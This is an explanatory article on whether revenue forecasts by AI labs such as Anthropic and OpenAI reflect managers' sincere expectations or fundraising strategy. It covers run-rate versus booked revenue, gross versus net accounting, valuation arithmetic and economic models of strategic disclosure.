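# Whether AI lab revenue targets express sincere beliefs or fundraising strategy

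## What is an AI lab revenue target, and what would make it sincere?

An AI lab revenue target is a figure that a company building advanced AI models gives for its own sales in some future period. The targets that draw the most attention come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both companies buy computing capacity well before they make the sales that must pay for it, and each has raised tens of billions of dollars from investors to cover the gap. Investors putting in that much money ask for revenue forecasts several years out, and the companies provide them. Wang (2026), in *Exclusive-Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say*, reported for Reuters in August 2026 that Anthropic forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that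 the company's revenue for the first six months of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

Investors use revenue targets to decide what a share is worth. Other people use them to infer what insiders expect of the technology, since a company that expects to sell $200 billion of AI in a single year must also expect AI to do a great deal of work that customers will pay for. That inference depends on managers believing the target, but they have a reason to state a high one whether or not they believe it, because a higher target supports a higher share price.

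A revenue target can be sincere and still be wrong. Managers who believed a figure that turns out far too high were sincerely optimistic, whereas those who knowingly raised or lowered a figure for its effect on the audience introduced strategic bias. Outsiders can't tell the two apart when the figure is published, and often can't for years afterwards.

### The numbers that go by the name of target

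Suppose a lab's finance team forecasts revenue of $60 billion next year, meaning it thinks revenue is as likely to land above that figure as below it. The head of sales gives the sales staff a goal of $70 billion, because a goal they all expected to reach wouldn't push them to sell more. The finance chief budgets for $55 billion so that the company can still pay its bills in a mediocre year. The company shows investors a base case of $60 billion, which it presents as the most likely scenario, and an upside case of $90 billion, in which a new product takes off. A bank that wants to run the company's share sale estimates $80 billion using its own model. A reporter who hears any one of these figures could write that the lab "targets" it, so the reported target could be anywhere from $55 billion to $90 billion without anyone at the lab having changed their mind.

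Two news reports on OpenAI's fourth quarter of 2026 described the same internal revenue figure as both a target and an expectation. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the company ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, nearly 20% short of that figure, which implies a figure of about $62 billion. The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026), which retells the Journal's story, refers to "internal targets" in one sentence and "internal outlook" in the next. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, refers to "targets" and then to "internal expectations". The difference matters because falling 20% short of a stretch goal is ordinary, but a company that falls 20% short of what its managers expected, with a month to go, has misjudged its own near future quite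 badly.

Even a forecast for the current quarter can be ambiguous. In *Anthropic’s turbo-growth is only half the AI story*, a May 2026 column for Reuters Breakingviews, Kwok wrote that Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion. According to a background note under the column, Anthropic told investors that sales "could reach at least" that amount. Readers can't tell from the column whether Anthropic meant the figure as an expected value, a possibility or a minimum.

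Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, stated a belief more clearly in a December 2025 remark reprinted by Fortune (2026). He said that Anthropic's revenue passing OpenAI's within a year was "maybe even the most likely world". He hedged and gave no dollar amount, but he was recognisably saying what he thought would happen.

At the other end, some figures come from outsiders and not from any manager. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in its spring 2026 funding round made sense only if revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%. The calculation shows what would have to happen to justify that price for buyers. It is evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect only to the extent that they agreed to sell at that price.

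The *internal outlook* is the figure managers use among themselves to plan and judge results. An *investor-facing figure* is a figure for future revenue that they give to current or prospective investors. The two may be identical.

### What counts as revenue

A target also depends on how the lab defines revenue. Labs mostly publicise annualised revenue, or run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to twelve months. Forlini notes that the recent period can be a quarter, a month or even one day, and OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its figure. Anthropic's method was made public by an anonymous source of Kwok's, whom the blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted. The company takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by use, multiplies them by 13 to cover 364 days, and adds twelve times its monthly subscription income.

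Booked revenue is what a company has earned over a period and entered in its accounts. Run rate and booked revenue are nearly the same for a company that grows slowly. For Anthropic in 2026 they were far apart, although each of the following figures is calculated correctly. In May the company announced a run rate above $47 billion. Kwok added the first quarter's revenue to the expected revenue of the second, doubled the sum, and got about $31 billion a year. 机器之心's *Q2吸金115亿美元！Anthropic创14倍神仙增速，华尔街估值体系失语* (2026), which draws on investor documents that Bloomberg had seen, instead multiplies second-quarter revenue of $11.5 billion by four to get about $46 billion.

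"Revenue in 2028" is ambiguous in the same way, because it can mean the year's booked total or the annualized run rate in December. If sales double smoothly over the year, the run rate at the end of December is twice the starting rate, while booked revenue is only 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times the starting rate. The December run rate therefore exceeds booked revenue by a factor of 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39. A reader who mistakes the run rate for booked revenue will overestimate it by about 39%, even if the lab is honest.

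Labs also differ in how they count sales made through partners. Many customers buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keeps a cut. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service this way. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue (gross revenue) and lists the provider's cut as an expense. On certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share (net revenue). If the cut were $20 (a figure chosen only for illustration), Anthropic would show $100 of revenue and OpenAI $80, though both would be left with $80.

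Both treatments comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and must deliver the product. Accountants call this the principal-versus-agent question, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* identified it as a likely focus for regulators. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. If the marketplaces took a 20% cut of those sales, switching from gross to net would lower Anthropic's reported revenue by about a tenth. The press reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as $70 billion in September 2026 and $50 billion in October largely because of this difference in method, and the lower number helped send the Nasdaq down 1.25% in a day, according to Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026).

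### Who sees the figures, and how they get out

Few people see a lab's full financial projections. Private investors receive them while deciding whether to buy shares, and bankers need them to price a share sale. Lenders want to know whether revenue will cover repayments, so they care more about the bad scenarios than the good ones. Staff hear some of the internal goals, and those who own shares have an interest in how outsiders react to the figures.

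The public learns of these targets through leaks. Reporters sometimes see the documents; parts of Anthropic's finances got out through drafts of its prospectus and pitches to prospective investors, as Nolan recounts. More often they have only people's word. 凤凰网's *OpenAI最强对手两年冲2000亿收入，估值剑指2万亿* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters story, attributes the 2028 forecast to two people who knew Anthropic's finances and cites four on how bankers and investors were using it. Anthropic did not immediately answer a request for comment. Readers therefore got the figure without knowing whether it was a base case, whether it was gross, or what had to go right for Anthropic to reach it.

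The people who leak have motives. Newsquawk's *Anthropic revenue run rate surpasses USD 65bln ahead of IPO*, a note from a market-news service, describes run-rate stories before a share sale as a routine way for companies and their bankers to anchor investors' valuations before audited numbers arrive. That may well be the usual motive, but it can't be the only one. The December story about OpenAI's shortfall appeared while the company was trying to raise money, and it is hard to see how it helped. Retellings also tend to obscure who spoke. The News International's headline describes OpenAI as "unveiling" its targets, but the Journal had relied on people familiar with the matter.

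Outsiders can now check one AI lab's booked revenue, Anthropic's, against public accounts, but its long-range figures are still known only through leaks. Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. Companies file an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, and American companies customarily include past results and risks but leave out revenue forecasts. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) put the company's value at the debut at $1.5 trillion.

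OpenAI is still private. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had submitted an S-1 confidentially, which let the regulator read the document without making it public. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the filing because it expected the news to leak. By December OpenAI had moved the expected listing to the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI was meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after interest fell short of an earlier plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more.

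### Three tests of sincerity

Whether a target is sincere depends on how it relates to what the managers think, and that relation can take more than one form.

A revenue target passes the *expectation test* if it is the managers' median or mean expectation. The median is the amount they think revenue is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. The mean is the average of all the outcomes they consider possible, weighted by probability. The two can differ widely for a business that might either grow very fast or stall. Suppose a manager thinks revenue in some future year has a 25% chance of being $400 billion, a 50% chance of being $150 billion and a 25% chance of being $50 billion. The median is $150 billion, and the mean is 0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 150 + 0.25 × 50, or $187.5 billion. This manager could honestly give about $190 billion as an average while seeing only a 25% chance of reaching it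 that year.

An ideal forecast would come with a range that conveys this spread. Anthropic's reported forecast for 2028, $190 billion to $200 billion, seems too narrow to do that. By the company's own announcements, its run rate went from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion the following May, and nobody could predict growth that fast to within 5% two years ahead. The range more likely reflects variation within one scenario, or two people remembering the figure differently.

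The *labelling test* is more lenient about the number but stricter about how managers describe it. Managers can sincerely show investors a favourable scenario they don't expect, provided they say it is favourable and believe it is as plausible as they suggest. But if the scenario leaks, that label can get lost as people retell the story. A figure that everyone in the meeting understood as an upside case may then be reported as what the company "expects", making the managers seem to have exaggerated when they hadn't.

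The *betting test* asks whether the managers would stake something of their own on the figure. It is useful because people can assent to a statement they would never act on, but the result depends on the terms of the bet. The manager in the example above should refuse an even-money bet that revenue will reach $187.5 billion, but accept a fairly priced contract that pays out in proportion to revenue, because that payout reflects the full size of the rare $400 billion outcome. Owning shares is roughly like holding such a contract. Bets also mislead when somebody else covers the losses. A manager who commits investors' money to data centres, for example, personally risks less than the sum committed.

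A figure can therefore pass one test and fail another. A clearly marked upside case fails the expectation test and passes the labelling test. (American securities law has its own, narrower, idea of an honestly held opinion.)

All three tests are worded as if "the managers" shared one belief. Suppose the chief executive expects $200 billion, the finance chief expects $130 billion, and the board approves $160 billion as a compromise. The company then states a figure that none of these people believes, though nobody has lied. At Anthropic, the seven co-founders, including Amodei, control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, but a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the board. The executive who describes the future to investors and the directors who oversee that executive may therefore have different beliefs and different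 reasons for holding them. It makes more sense to ask whether a particular person believed a figure when giving it to a particular audience than to ask what "Anthropic" or "OpenAI" believes.

### Two readings of the same figures

On the sincere reading, the labs tell investors roughly what they think. Willison (2026) defended Anthropic's run rate in May against people who dismissed it because it came from Anthropic. He argued that the company had published the figure while announcing a $65 billion funding round, so lying would be securities fraud, and the S-1 would soon expose it. This is a good argument about current revenue but a weaker one about a 2028 forecast, which no filing can contradict until the year is over. Anthropic's recent growth also supports the sincere reading. Going from $47 billion to $200 billion means growing a little more than fourfold in over two years, and the company's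 run rate had just grown fivefold in about five months. Someone who had watched that from inside might think $200 billion cautious.

On the fundraising reading, a lab starts with the valuation it wants and sets a revenue target to support it. *Anthropic Expects Mind-Blowing $200 Billion Revenue in 2028 as IPO Looms* (Duprey, 2026) described the 2028 number as a pitch to justify a $2 trillion listing. Investors would then be paying $10 for each dollar of 2028 revenue, and at that ratio another $10 billion in the forecast would add $100 billion to the valuation. Managers do seem to care about particular valuations. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI was weighing a delay because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was holding out for $1 trillion. Still, investors would ask a scrupulous company for a forecast too, so a figure that helps to raise money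 may also be sincere.

Other evidence could help distinguish the two readings. If managers believe their targets, their internal forecasts should match the figures they give investors, once both use the same definition of revenue. They should also be willing to sign contracts they could pay for only with the forecast revenue. If the targets are meant to raise the valuation, the figures for investors should be higher than the internal ones, and the gap should widen when the company needs money. Repeated misses would fit either reading, because sincere optimists also fall short.

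## How much revenue does a given valuation require?

An investor who buys a share today hopes to sell it later for more, and the later price will depend largely on how the company's sales have grown by then. A valuation therefore implies a revenue figure. To work it out, the investor needs the yearly return they want and the revenue multiple they expect at the time of sale. A revenue multiple is a company's value divided by its revenue in a stated year. The formula is:

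required revenue in year T = value today × (1 + required return)^T ÷ multiple expected in year T

Take a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its IPO, and an investor who wants 20% a year for two years. The company must be worth $1.5 trillion × 1.2², or $2.16 trillion, at the end of that time. If investors then pay $10 for each dollar of yearly revenue, the company needs revenue of $216 billion. Other inputs give quite different answers:

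| Value today | Required return | Years | Multiple | Required revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | 20% | 2 | 10 | $216 billion |
| $2 trillion | 20% | 2 | 10 | $288 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | 10% | 2 | 10 | $182 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | 30% | 2 | 10 | $254 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | 20% | 2 | 20 | $108 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | 20% | 2 | 5 | $432 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | 20% | 4 | 10 | $311 billion |
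| $1.5 trillion | 20% | 4 | 5 | $622 billion |

Over two years, tripling the required annual return from 10% to 30% raises the required revenue by only about 40%. The multiple of revenue at which investors value the company matters much more, and nobody can observe it in advance. It depends on how fast the company is still growing and how much of its revenue it keeps as profit. Suppose investors will pay 25 times a company's yearly profit. If the company keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales, it is worth 10 times its revenue, but if it keeps 20 cents, it is worth only 5 times. An AI lab could therefore hit its revenue target and still be worth half of what its shareholders had hoped, because computing costs left it with half the expected profit.

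The formula also leaves out new shares. If a lab issues 3% more shares each year to pay staff and raise money, each existing share becomes a smaller slice of the company, and the $216 billion rises to about $229 billion.

### Why Anthropic's bankers looked to 2028

Bankers usually apply a multiple to this year's or next year's revenue. For Anthropic they used 2028 revenue, which the company forecast at $190 billion to $200 billion. Wang, citing people involved, gives two reasons. Anthropic was growing so fast that its current revenue was a poor guide to its size even a year later. It was also spending so heavily on chips, training and hiring that its current earnings, the usual basis for valuing an established company, didn't show what it might earn once revenue outgrew those costs.

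Two recent listings set a precedent for using forecasts years ahead. Backers of Cerebras Systems, which makes AI chips, pointed to expected 2028 revenue before its IPO earlier in 2026. Projections for SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, ran to 2029 before it listed in June.

To choose a multiple, bankers also needed companies to compare Anthropic with. According to Wang, they considered SpaceX, the data-analysis company Palantir and the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare. In August, Palantir's value was 53 times its expected 2026 revenue, and SpaceX and Cloudflare were both at 41.6 times. None of these companies is much like Anthropic, and their multiples were among the highest on the stock market.

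The choice of year may have made little difference to the price. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 as $33.2 billion. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and 41.6 times that is $2.1 trillion. Ten times the 2028 forecast is $1.9 trillion to $2 trillion. The two methods roughly agree because the 2028 forecast is about four times 2026 revenue, while the multiple applied to it is about a quarter as large.

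But the choice does affect how much investors must take on trust, since they will be able to check Anthropic's 2026 revenue within months.

### What the IPO price implied

Anthropic sold shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which was 7.5 to 7.9 times its own forecast of 2028 revenue. That ratio uses today's price, whereas the multiple in the formula uses the price at the later date. A buyer who believed the forecast and wanted a return of 20% a year needed the company to be worth $2.16 trillion at the end of 2028, or about 11 times that year's revenue. If the buyer expected a multiple of only 10, Anthropic would have to beat its forecast by about a tenth to provide that return, and merely meeting the forecast would return 14% a year.

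Wang's sources used enterprise value, which excludes a company's cash because a buyer of the company would get the cash too. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments before the IPO at $122 billion. The company then raised $81 billion from the public, and Oreskovic reports that Google, Nvidia and other partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock. Subtracting these three amounts, and ignoring debt, gives an enterprise value of about $1.27 trillion, or 6.5 times forecast 2028 revenue.

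We can't tell from the price how far buyers believed the forecast. A buyer who cut the forecast by a third, to $130 billion, could still have justified paying $1.5 trillion by expecting a multiple of 16 or 17. Published estimates of Anthropic's value differ even more. *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the research firm New Constructs valued the company at as little as $144 billion. With a 20% return and a multiple of 10, that valuation would require 2028 revenue of only $21 billion, well below what Anthropic had already booked in nine months of 2026. New Constructs must therefore have mainly doubted how much profit Anthropic would make on its sales.

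Goldman Sachs, one of the banks leading the IPO, was at the other extreme, with its analysts forecasting revenue of $685 billion in 2030. With that much revenue, a buyer at $1.5 trillion could earn 20% a year even if the valuation fell to 4.5 times revenue. PitchBook had calculated in the spring that a $965 billion valuation required 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion. That range scales proportionally to roughly $540 billion to $700 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, and Goldman's forecast falls inside it. Goldman's analysts may have thought the price fair, but one would also expect a forecast in this range from a bank that had started with the price and worked backward to the revenue.

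### Does the forecast set the price, or the price the forecast?

A lab's managers might sincerely forecast $200 billion of revenue and arrive at a $2 trillion valuation, or they might start with the valuation they want and work backwards to the revenue. Outsiders can see the same two numbers in both cases. A year of very fast growth can also raise the forecast and the valuation together without either causing the other.

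A change in the multiple helps to separate these cases. If AI shares fall and investors will pay only 7 times 2028 revenue instead of 10, managers who believe their $200 billion forecast have no reason to change it, and the valuation drops to $1.4 trillion, but managers who insist on a $2 trillion valuation now need a forecast of $286 billion. So if a forecast rises just as investors become less willing to pay, with no good news about sales, managers probably raised it to get the valuation they wanted. A forecast that holds while the valuation falls is only modest evidence of sincerity, because managers who had padded a forecast would also be reluctant to withdraw it during a share sale. If both fall, outsiders learn little, since bad sales would lower them together.

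The order of events can also help show whether a forecast is sincere. A sincere forecast should change after news about the business, such as a strong quarter or a failed product, and the price should follow. If the desired valuation comes before the higher forecast, that suggests managers worked backwards. But outsiders see the order of the leaks, which may differ from the order in which managers made their decisions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Could Seek $2 Trillion Valuation in Record IPO* (2026) appeared on 13 August, and Reuters published the 2028 forecast the next day, though Anthropic may have drawn up that forecast months earlier.

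The timing of forecast revisions is similarly hard to interpret. If managers revise their forecasts only when they are raising money, the forecasts probably serve the fundraising. But outsiders mostly see forecasts when a company is raising money, so they would see this pattern even if managers updated their figures every month. Applying this test would require a record of any internal revisions made between fundraising rounds.

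Anthropic's IPO nearly fits the case of a falling multiple. In August investors expected a valuation of at least $2 trillion. By mid-October some were discussing about $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $16.8 Billion Revenue Shapes Proposed IPO Debate* (2026), and on 10 November Anthropic began marketing the shares at up to $1.4 trillion. Stanciuc was still giving the company's forecast for 2028 as $190 billion to $200 billion that day. As far as outsiders know, Anthropic accepted a lower valuation without raising its forecast to defend the higher one, as sincere managers would.

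The ten-to-one ratio between $2 trillion and $200 billion is weak evidence that somebody worked backwards from one to the other, because investors could reach the same valuation without the 2028 revenue figure. TechSpot's *Anthropic is heading toward the largest IPO ever* (2026) reports that investors expected annualised revenue of $100 billion to $120 billion by the end of 2026. Two trillion dollars is 17 to 20 times that.

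### OpenAI's reduced round

OpenAI's fundraising in autumn 2026 is a harder case because the price moved several times in a few weeks. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, reports that the company was considering a valuation of $1.2 trillion in mid-September and by the end of the month was in talks to raise at least $30 billion at about $1.4 trillion. With a 20% return and a multiple of 10, the increase raises the required 2028 revenue from $173 billion to $202 billion. Two weeks of sales news can hardly account for that. One person familiar with the talks said investors were leading the demand, which would mean they had become willing to pay a higher multiple.

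In October OpenAI's reported annualised revenue dropped from $70 billion to $50 billion, mostly because partner sales were counted differently. News followed on 22 October that OpenAI had lowered its valuation to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) attributes the cut to investors who had objected to the higher price. A week later the company reduced the amount it sought from $30 billion to about $20 billion. By then AI shares were falling and some investors had trimmed their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). By 6 November OpenAI had reportedly raised $11 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

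The price fell by a smaller proportion than the revenue figure, so the lower figure may not have caused the lower price. A valuation of $1.4 trillion was 20 times annualised revenue of $70 billion, and $1.25 trillion is 25 times $50 billion. Investors using a multiple of 20 would have offered only $1 trillion. They seem to have understood that a change of accounting method left OpenAI with the same cash as before. The surprise may still have reduced their trust in the company. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) describes investors as frustrated by how little they could see of its finances.

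OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2026 rose while its valuation fell. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a Chinese summary of a report by The Information, says that OpenAI had recently told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026, about 16% more than it had forecast earlier. This fits the suspicious pattern described above but has an innocent explanation. OpenAI had already booked about $22 billion by the end of September and expected nearly $13 billion in the fourth quarter. An annualised rate of $50 billion produces $12.5 billion a quarter, so the forecast needed hardly any further growth, and managers had little room to exaggerate it.

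They had much more latitude with the 2027 forecast, which was about $105 billion. At the reduced valuation, investors would pay 12 times that figure. If the run rate starts 2027 at $50 billion and grows by a constant percentage each month, OpenAI books $105 billion only if the run rate reaches about $190 billion by December. That is nearly fourfold growth in a year, or about 12% a month. Forlini reports that the run rate at the end of November was roughly the same as two months earlier.

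OpenAI's managers had expected the run rate to reach about $62 billion by the start of 2027. It would then have to grow only about 2.7-fold over the year to produce the same $105 billion in revenue. If they built the forecast that way and still expect the same growth, the lower starting point reduces the forecast to about $85 billion. One would expect sincere managers to tell investors this, unless they had a new reason to expect faster growth. At 12 times revenue, cutting the forecast by $20 billion while the round was still open would lower the valuation by about $240 billion.

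## When does it pay managers to state a figure they do not expect?

A higher forecast raises a lab's valuation only if investors believe it, and investors know how much managers stand to gain from one. Whether managers benefit from inflating a forecast therefore depends on how investors respond to a figure they already suspect is too high.

Economists study this problem as strategic disclosure, and their models differ mainly in how much a false statement harms the person who makes it. They range from models in which lying does the speaker no harm to models in which lying is impossible because listeners can check. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, places managers' forecasts between the two, since a false forecast does the manager some harm but not enough to rule it out.

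### When talk costs nothing

If a manager wants the highest possible share price regardless of the truth, and nobody will ever check what the manager says, investors learn nothing from it. Smith proves this in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9 Cheap Talk*. If two statements led to different prices, every manager, including those with poor prospects, would make the one that led to the higher price, and investors would stop paying more for it. A lab would therefore get the same price whether it forecast $400 billion or $200 billion.

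Economists call a claim *cheap talk* if nobody can verify it and making it does not itself harm the speaker. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that cheap talk can still carry some information if the speaker wants to mislead the listener only by a limited amount. A lab plausibly meets this condition, because its managers may want investors to be somewhat too hopeful, but the next funding round will go badly if investors are far too hopeful.

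Suppose investors initially think that revenue in some future year is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $300 billion. The manager has a better estimate. Investors want their own estimate to match the manager's, while the manager wants theirs to be $30 billion higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between investors' estimate and the one that side wants. If the $300 billion range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the manager's bias, b, is 0.1.

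Investors can't take an exact figure at face value here. If they did, a manager who expected $150 billion would say $180 billion. If they learned to subtract $30 billion, the manager would say $210 billion, and so on. The most the manager can credibly convey is whether revenue will be "low" or "high", and the line between the two has to fall at a particular point, a. Investors who hear "low" estimate the middle of the low range, a/2, and those who hear "high" estimate (1 + a)/2. A manager who expects exactly a must find the two equally attractive, or managers near the line would switch sides. That manager would like investors to believe a + b, which must therefore lie halfway between the two estimates:

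a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = 0.5 − 2b

With b = 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" falls at 0.3, or $90 billion. Investors who hear "low" estimate $45 billion, and those who hear "high" estimate $195 billion. Suppose a manager expects $70 billion and would like investors to believe $100 billion. Saying "low" puts investors' estimate $55 billion below what the manager would like, but the only available lie, "high", would put it $95 billion above, so the manager tells the truth.

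Everything above $90 billion, though, counts as "high". A manager who expects $100 billion and one who expects $290 billion are in effect making the same statement, and investors learn nothing more from the precise number either gives. The statement still reduces investors' typical error (the standard deviation) from about $87 billion to about $53 billion.

How much managers can convey depends on b, the amount by which they want to mislead investors. By the general formula in Jiang's slides, they can convey three categories only if b is less than $25 billion, and they can convey nothing once it reaches $75 billion. There is also always an outcome in which investors ignore whatever managers say, so managers don't bother to say anything meaningful. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, sets out the case for expecting the most informative outcome instead.

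If Anthropic's forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028 were cheap talk, an outsider could infer from it only that the company's managers don't expect 2028 to be a poor year.

### Padding that everyone expects

Investors in AI labs have seen many forecasts and probably expect some padding. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed how exaggeration can persist even when it fools nobody. In Stein's model, which concerns current earnings rather than forecasts, managers can raise this year's profit by giving up a larger amount of next year's, for instance by skimping on investments that outsiders can't see. Investors know this and subtract a typical amount from reported profit, so a manager who doesn't inflate profit has it discounted anyway.

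In the model, managers go on boosting this year's earnings until one more dollar costs them this many dollars next year:

(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here r is the yearly return investors require, π is the fraction of their shares that managers are about to sell, and α is how much an extra dollar of earnings today raises investors' estimate of earnings in each later year. With r at 10%, π at 10% and α at 0.5, managers will give up to $1.83 of next year's earnings to show one more dollar now. If they weren't selling any shares, they would give up at most $1.10.

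The same logic applies to forecasts. Suppose investors believe that labs inflate their forecasts by 25%. A lab that expects $160 billion says $200 billion, and investors divide by 1.25 to get $160 billion. If the lab had said $160 billion, investors would have assumed it expected $128 billion, and at ten times revenue they would have valued it at $320 billion less. Stein likens the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player makes the individually sensible choice and both end up worse off.

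The managers in this example don't expect to reach $200 billion, but the investors they present it to know to divide it by 1.25. The figure misleads only people who read it in a newspaper and don't know to make that adjustment. So an outsider who assumes leaked targets are what insiders believe could be badly wrong, even if no investor has lost money through deception.

All of this assumes that investors know how much padding to remove. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) describes a model by Fischer and Verrecchia in which investors are unsure what managers want, so they can't remove the padding exactly and respond less to anything managers say. Suppose a lab forecasts $200 billion in revenue, and investors think it equally likely that the lab expects $200 billion and that it expects $150 billion. They will expect $175 billion, undervaluing the lab if it is honest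 and overvaluing it if it is not. Investors in AI labs are probably closer to this position than to Stein's, since they can't know how much Altman or Amodei cares about a particular valuation.

Stein expected the pressure to be greatest on companies that must keep issuing stock, which the labs have had to do. He expected less of it at start-ups whose current earnings are a poor guide to the future. That describes the labs' profits, because they are young companies with heavy costs, but investors rely heavily on their current revenue. Bringing $100 million of pay-by-use sales forward into the 28-day window behind Anthropic's run rate would raise that rate by 13 times as much, or $1.3 billion. This possibility is not evidence that Anthropic has done so, and an investor with monthly figures would notice the dip that followed.

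### What a false figure costs

In Stein's model, managers limit how much they boost earnings because doing so wastes money. Raising a forecast wastes no money, so if labs pad their revenue targets, something else must keep them to 25% rather than 500%.

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) extends Sobel and Crawford's model with a penalty for lying that rises ever faster as the lie gets bigger. The penalty might be legal, or it might be the work of making false numbers look right or a plain dislike of lying. Almost every speaker in this model exaggerates, and the listener discounts the claim, much as in Stein's model.

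The manager in the earlier example wants investors to expect $30 billion more than the manager does. Suppose this manager minds overstating the figure by a given amount as much as missing the desired belief by that amount. A manager who expects $150 billion then says about $180 billion, and investors subtract $30 billion. If the manager minds overstating half as much, the stated figure rises to about $208 billion and investors subtract $58 billion. Either way, investors recover the $150 billion exactly, which they couldn't do when the manager didn't mind overstating.

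This stops working at the top of the range. Investors know revenue can't exceed $300 billion, so managers with the best prospects can't exaggerate beyond that. At the higher cost of lying, every manager who expects more than about $259 billion says $300 billion, and investors can't tell them apart. Real revenue has no such ceiling, but investors would presumably stop taking a lab seriously above some figure, and the most hopeful managers might all state a target just below it.

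Kartik also shows that having a few credulous listeners can lead speakers to exaggerate, even when lying carries no penalty. Recruits may be the most likely to be credulous. A lab that pays staff partly in shares has a reason to make those shares look valuable, and an engineer weighing a job offer sees far less of the accounts than a fund investing $1 billion.

### Facts that investors can check

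Investors don't have to rely on the forecast alone. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) show that when sellers can keep quiet but can't lie, the opposite case to cheap talk, they end up revealing everything.

Suppose three labs keep 60, 40 and 20 cents of each dollar of sales after computing costs, and each can prove its figure. If all three stay silent, investors assume that each keeps the average, 40 cents. The lab that keeps 60 cents therefore gains by opening its books. The two silent labs now average 30 cents, so the one that keeps 40 opens its books too, and investors conclude that the last silent lab keeps the least.

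This reasoning applies to facts a lab can prove, such as past sales and signed contracts. Nobody can prove 2028 revenue in 2026, but the provable facts limit what a lab can plausibly forecast. An investor who can see sales by customer and month can ask which customers will supply the growth, and a lab that inflated its forecast would have to inflate its answer too. Access to this data therefore makes lying harder, though it helps less when the forecast depends on products the lab hasn't built yet.

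It also gives investors a reason to read silence as bad news. By this logic, the OpenAI investors who were frustrated at how little they could see should have assumed the worst about whatever the company held back. Investors evidently didn't, since OpenAI's autumn round still raised billions. A lab also has honest reasons for secrecy, because competitors could use its prices and customer list. Once investors accept that, they can no longer assume that silence means bad news.

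### Checking the figure afterwards

Investors can check an earnings forecast only after the year ends. Rogers and Stocken tested whether this later check restrains managers, using 955 forecasts of yearly earnings per share that 600 listed companies issued between 1996 and 2000. They combined several signs, such as disagreement among analysts, to measure how hard each company's earnings were to predict. They reasoned that investors would struggle to catch a manager exaggerating when nobody could have predicted the earnings well.

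When earnings were hard to predict, companies in financial distress gave more optimistic forecasts than healthy ones. Companies in industries dominated by a few firms gave more pessimistic forecasts, possibly because they wanted to discourage new competitors. Forecasts made further ahead were generally more optimistic. Investors allowed for some of this bias, as share prices rose less on good news when the company's circumstances suggested that the news was inflated. They initially took bad news at face value, although it was on average no less biased than good news.

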